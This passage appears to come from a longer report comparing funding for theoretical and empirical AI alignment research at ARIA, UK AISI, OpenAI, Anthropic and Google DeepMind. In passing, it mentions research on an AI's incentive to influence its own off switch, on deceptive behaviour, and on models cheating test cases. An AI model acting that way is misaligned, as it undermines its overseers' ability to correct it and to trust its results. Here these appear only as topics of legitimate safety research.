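Ammann's May 2026 thesis starts from the observation that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. The programme, which ends in December 2027, is building open-source tools that let large numbers of agents write software together with proofs that it is correct. The agents do the hard work of finding the proofs, a small trusted program checks them, and people concentrate on the specification and the assumptions. Ammann's most ambitious comparison is with the relational model of 1970, which gave databases a common foundation.

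Cybersecurity comes first partly because formal verification has already been tested there. In HACMS, an American military research programme, attackers spent a long time trying to break formally verified software on real machines, including a manned helicopter, and failed to break the verified parts. But the effort of verification scaled poorly with the size of the system, a problem Ammann hopes AI agents will fix.

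In September 2026 ARIA opened a rolling call for teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each finished system. The history of cryptography supports a similar combination of proofs and attacks. Working in short cycles also resembles empirical iteration, although the programme began as one of the most theory-focused in the field.

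This counts against paying a special team to build AI systems for formal work when ordinary models are improving so fast, but not against formal methods in general, since ARIA moved money towards them. Dalrymple expects progress in formal methods and in ordinary models to be mutually helpful. AI companies want hard new tasks to train on, and a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of test cases because a proof has to cover every case.

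The change counts more heavily against the original route to safety, which depended on an international agreement about gatekeepers that Ammann now considers less likely. The programme still offers a way to check what AI systems produce, which should make society harder to attack but does not align the systems. Ammann lists whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question, and the programme relies on other people's alignment methods to keep them steerable.

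The machine-learning team's two-year plan went out of date before the team could start. This is a warning for theorists too, because a ten-year project runs a greater risk of becoming outdated, unless better models make it more valuable, as ARIA expects them to do for its tools.

### The UK Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Its first partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, ARIA and Anthropic. The fund has since grown to more than £27 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total, and has no say in which projects are funded. Most funded projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power and expert advice.

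OpenAI says the project covers computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, cognitive science, and information theory and cryptography. All but cognitive science are mainly theoretical, so a mathematician who had never trained a neural network could reasonably apply. None of these fields was a research direction in Open Philanthropy's 2021 request.

The share of the money that goes to theory is harder to work out. A cryptographer might get £50,000 and a psychologist £1 million, and people trained in game theory often run experiments. The research questions can also be studied either way. UK AISI asks, for example, which choices about a network's design and training most strongly favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, which someone could study by proving theorems, training a few hundred small models, or both. A sensible count would have to check what each funded team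 plans to do, and even then many projects would fall between theory and experiment.

### What the companies said and what they paid for

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until the end of January 2021. *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* contains no complaint about the company. In it, he wrote that he was optimistic about theoretical research and thought it had a good chance of yielding big improvements within a few years, which leading companies would then adopt. In *AMA*, he estimated a roughly 50–50 chance of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should just work. He said most people around him thought this unlikely but were excited for him to try.

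He also noticed that researchers who leaned more toward experiments were more optimistic than he was about how much people could verify and whether they could solve alignment as they went along. He thought these researchers' intuitions were coherent but that nobody had written them up well.

In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI's Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu described an iterative, empirical programme in three stages. OpenAI would train AI with human feedback, then train AI to help people evaluate other AI, and finally train AI to do alignment research. They thought OpenAI could probably build useful AI researchers without fundamentally new ideas. They admitted that the hardest part of the problem might have little to do with giving a model the right training signal. Christiano had left OpenAI to work on roughly that part.

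In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received the promised share. The team's work was mostly experimental, so a company that prefers experiments to theory may still not give its safety experiments the resources it promised.

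OpenAI now describes a division of labour in which it does the research that needs frontier models and large amounts of computing power, while outsiders explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, where it thinks companies often have no advantage. It believes that releasing gradually more capable models reveals problems early. It wants some of this outside work to be useful even if today's main methods stop working as models grow. Christiano and Resolution make nearly the same argument for theory.

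OpenAI's $7.5 million is a small sum for the company. Its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, as Sherwood News reported. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $7.5 million in a little over three hours. For theorists it is still a lot of money, about six times ARC's two-year grant.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should make safety cases before frontier training. This would matter for theory because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Such a safety case could rely on tests of earlier models, which assumes the next model will resemble them. Or it could rely on an argument about what the training method produces, like Buhl and colleagues' unfinished sketch of a safety case based on debate. A strict rule would therefore create a large demand for theory, while a lenient one would mostly lead to more reports on earlier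 models.

Paul Christiano is executive director of ARC and a technical advisor at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, has also appointed him to its board. He joins the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI and will be a non-voting observer on the company's own board. In his government job, he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

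The appointment concerns oversight, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has adopted any of ARC's ideas. It does allow a leading theorist to question whether the company's evidence is good enough. Readers should keep his formal role in mind when weighing his views on the company's methods.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) said that alignment might be fairly easy, hard but solvable with a lot of work, or practically impossible. Anthropic did not know which was true and wanted a mixture of research that would help in each case. But it expected to learn mainly from experiments, and argued that researchers needed access to the most capable models because some serious problems might appear only in them. If alignment was practically impossible, Anthropic saw its job as collecting evidence that alignment was failing and raising the alarm. The closest thing it had to a guarantee was interpretability,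 which it hoped might one day let people check a network the way programmers review code.

Anthropic now sets out its plans mainly in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This makes the pessimistic case of 2023 harder to act on, because the company might keep building even if it found good evidence that alignment was failing.

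Google DeepMind has probably done the most theory of the three. Its researchers worked with Irving on a 2023 paper about making debate efficient enough to be practical, and later on prover–estimator debate. Tom Everitt and others study "causal incentives", using diagrams to work out when an AI would gain from influencing something, such as its own off switch. Ryan Carey, one of Everitt's collaborators, wrote in the comments on *AMA* that they want to prove either that designers can remove an AI's incentive to control particular things, or that this is impossible under realistic assumptions. An impossibility proof would also be useful, because it could justify moving people to other approaches.

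Theory is still a small part of DeepMind's work. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its researchers favoured methods that developers could add to current training at short notice, because nobody knows how soon AGI will arrive. A theorem that needs five more years of work does badly by that standard, however important it might become.

In September 2026 several company leaders called for slower development, which theorists would need for their work to come before scaling. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied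 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and Donald Trump said that the US would not be "putting on brakes". Evaluators can find problems, but their presence alone doesn't give theorists more time. A pause of a few weeks would make little difference to ARC, which may need months just to test its current approach. A coordinated slowdown of a year or two might help, but nobody has agreed to one.

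### Merit, applicants and time

Some of these sums reflect a funder's judgment about whether theory works. Open Philanthropy was judging merit when it wrote in 2016 that it was unconvinced by MIRI's approach, and so was Dalrymple when he decided that a special machine-learning team was no longer worth £18 million. Most of the other figures depend at least as much on who could apply, what their work costs and when the funder wanted results.

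If 100 people apply to a fund, five of them theorists, and the fund accepts a fifth of each group, theory gets one of the 20 grants even though the funder treated everyone alike. The 2021 request asked only for work with deep learning systems, which excluded theorists from competing for that money. The funder may have decided against a wider competition because it expected few good theorists to apply, and Christiano's modest hiring plans suggest that this would have been reasonable.

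Theorists also cost less to fund because they need less computing power. If ten theorists and ten experimenters each earn $200,000, and the experimenters need another $3 million of computing power, theory receives 29% of the money but employs half the people. Comparing Redwood's grants with ARC's therefore exaggerates the difference in effort, though computing costs alone are unlikely to explain a ratio of eleven to one.

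A shortage of people could limit theory even when money is plentiful. Resolution's grant will test this, because Resolution plans to hire dozens of people. If it hires people who would otherwise have worked at ARC or UK AISI, the total amount of theory may hardly change. If it attracts mathematicians who had never considered alignment, the small size of earlier grants was probably holding the field back.

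Deadlines also favour experiments. A six-monthly progress report is harder to write for someone who has spent the time discovering that a definition doesn't work than for someone who trains a model every week. ARC's two-year grant of November 2022 would have ended in late 2024, so a funder who reviewed the work then would not have seen ARC's sampling target or its published results on random networks, which came later. Carey gave a similar example in 2021, when he conceded that the work on causal incentives had not engaged much with safety in the past year, partly because the projects had to fit within people's PhDs.

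Patient funding also carries a risk, since MIRI had years of general support and its main programme still failed. Neither case shows how long a funder should wait. It would help if funders asked theorists to name a result that they expect within a year or two and that outsiders can check, as ARC now can. Funders could also publish how many theoretical proposals they received and their reasons for any rejections. Without that information, a small grant total could reflect either bad ideas or few applications.
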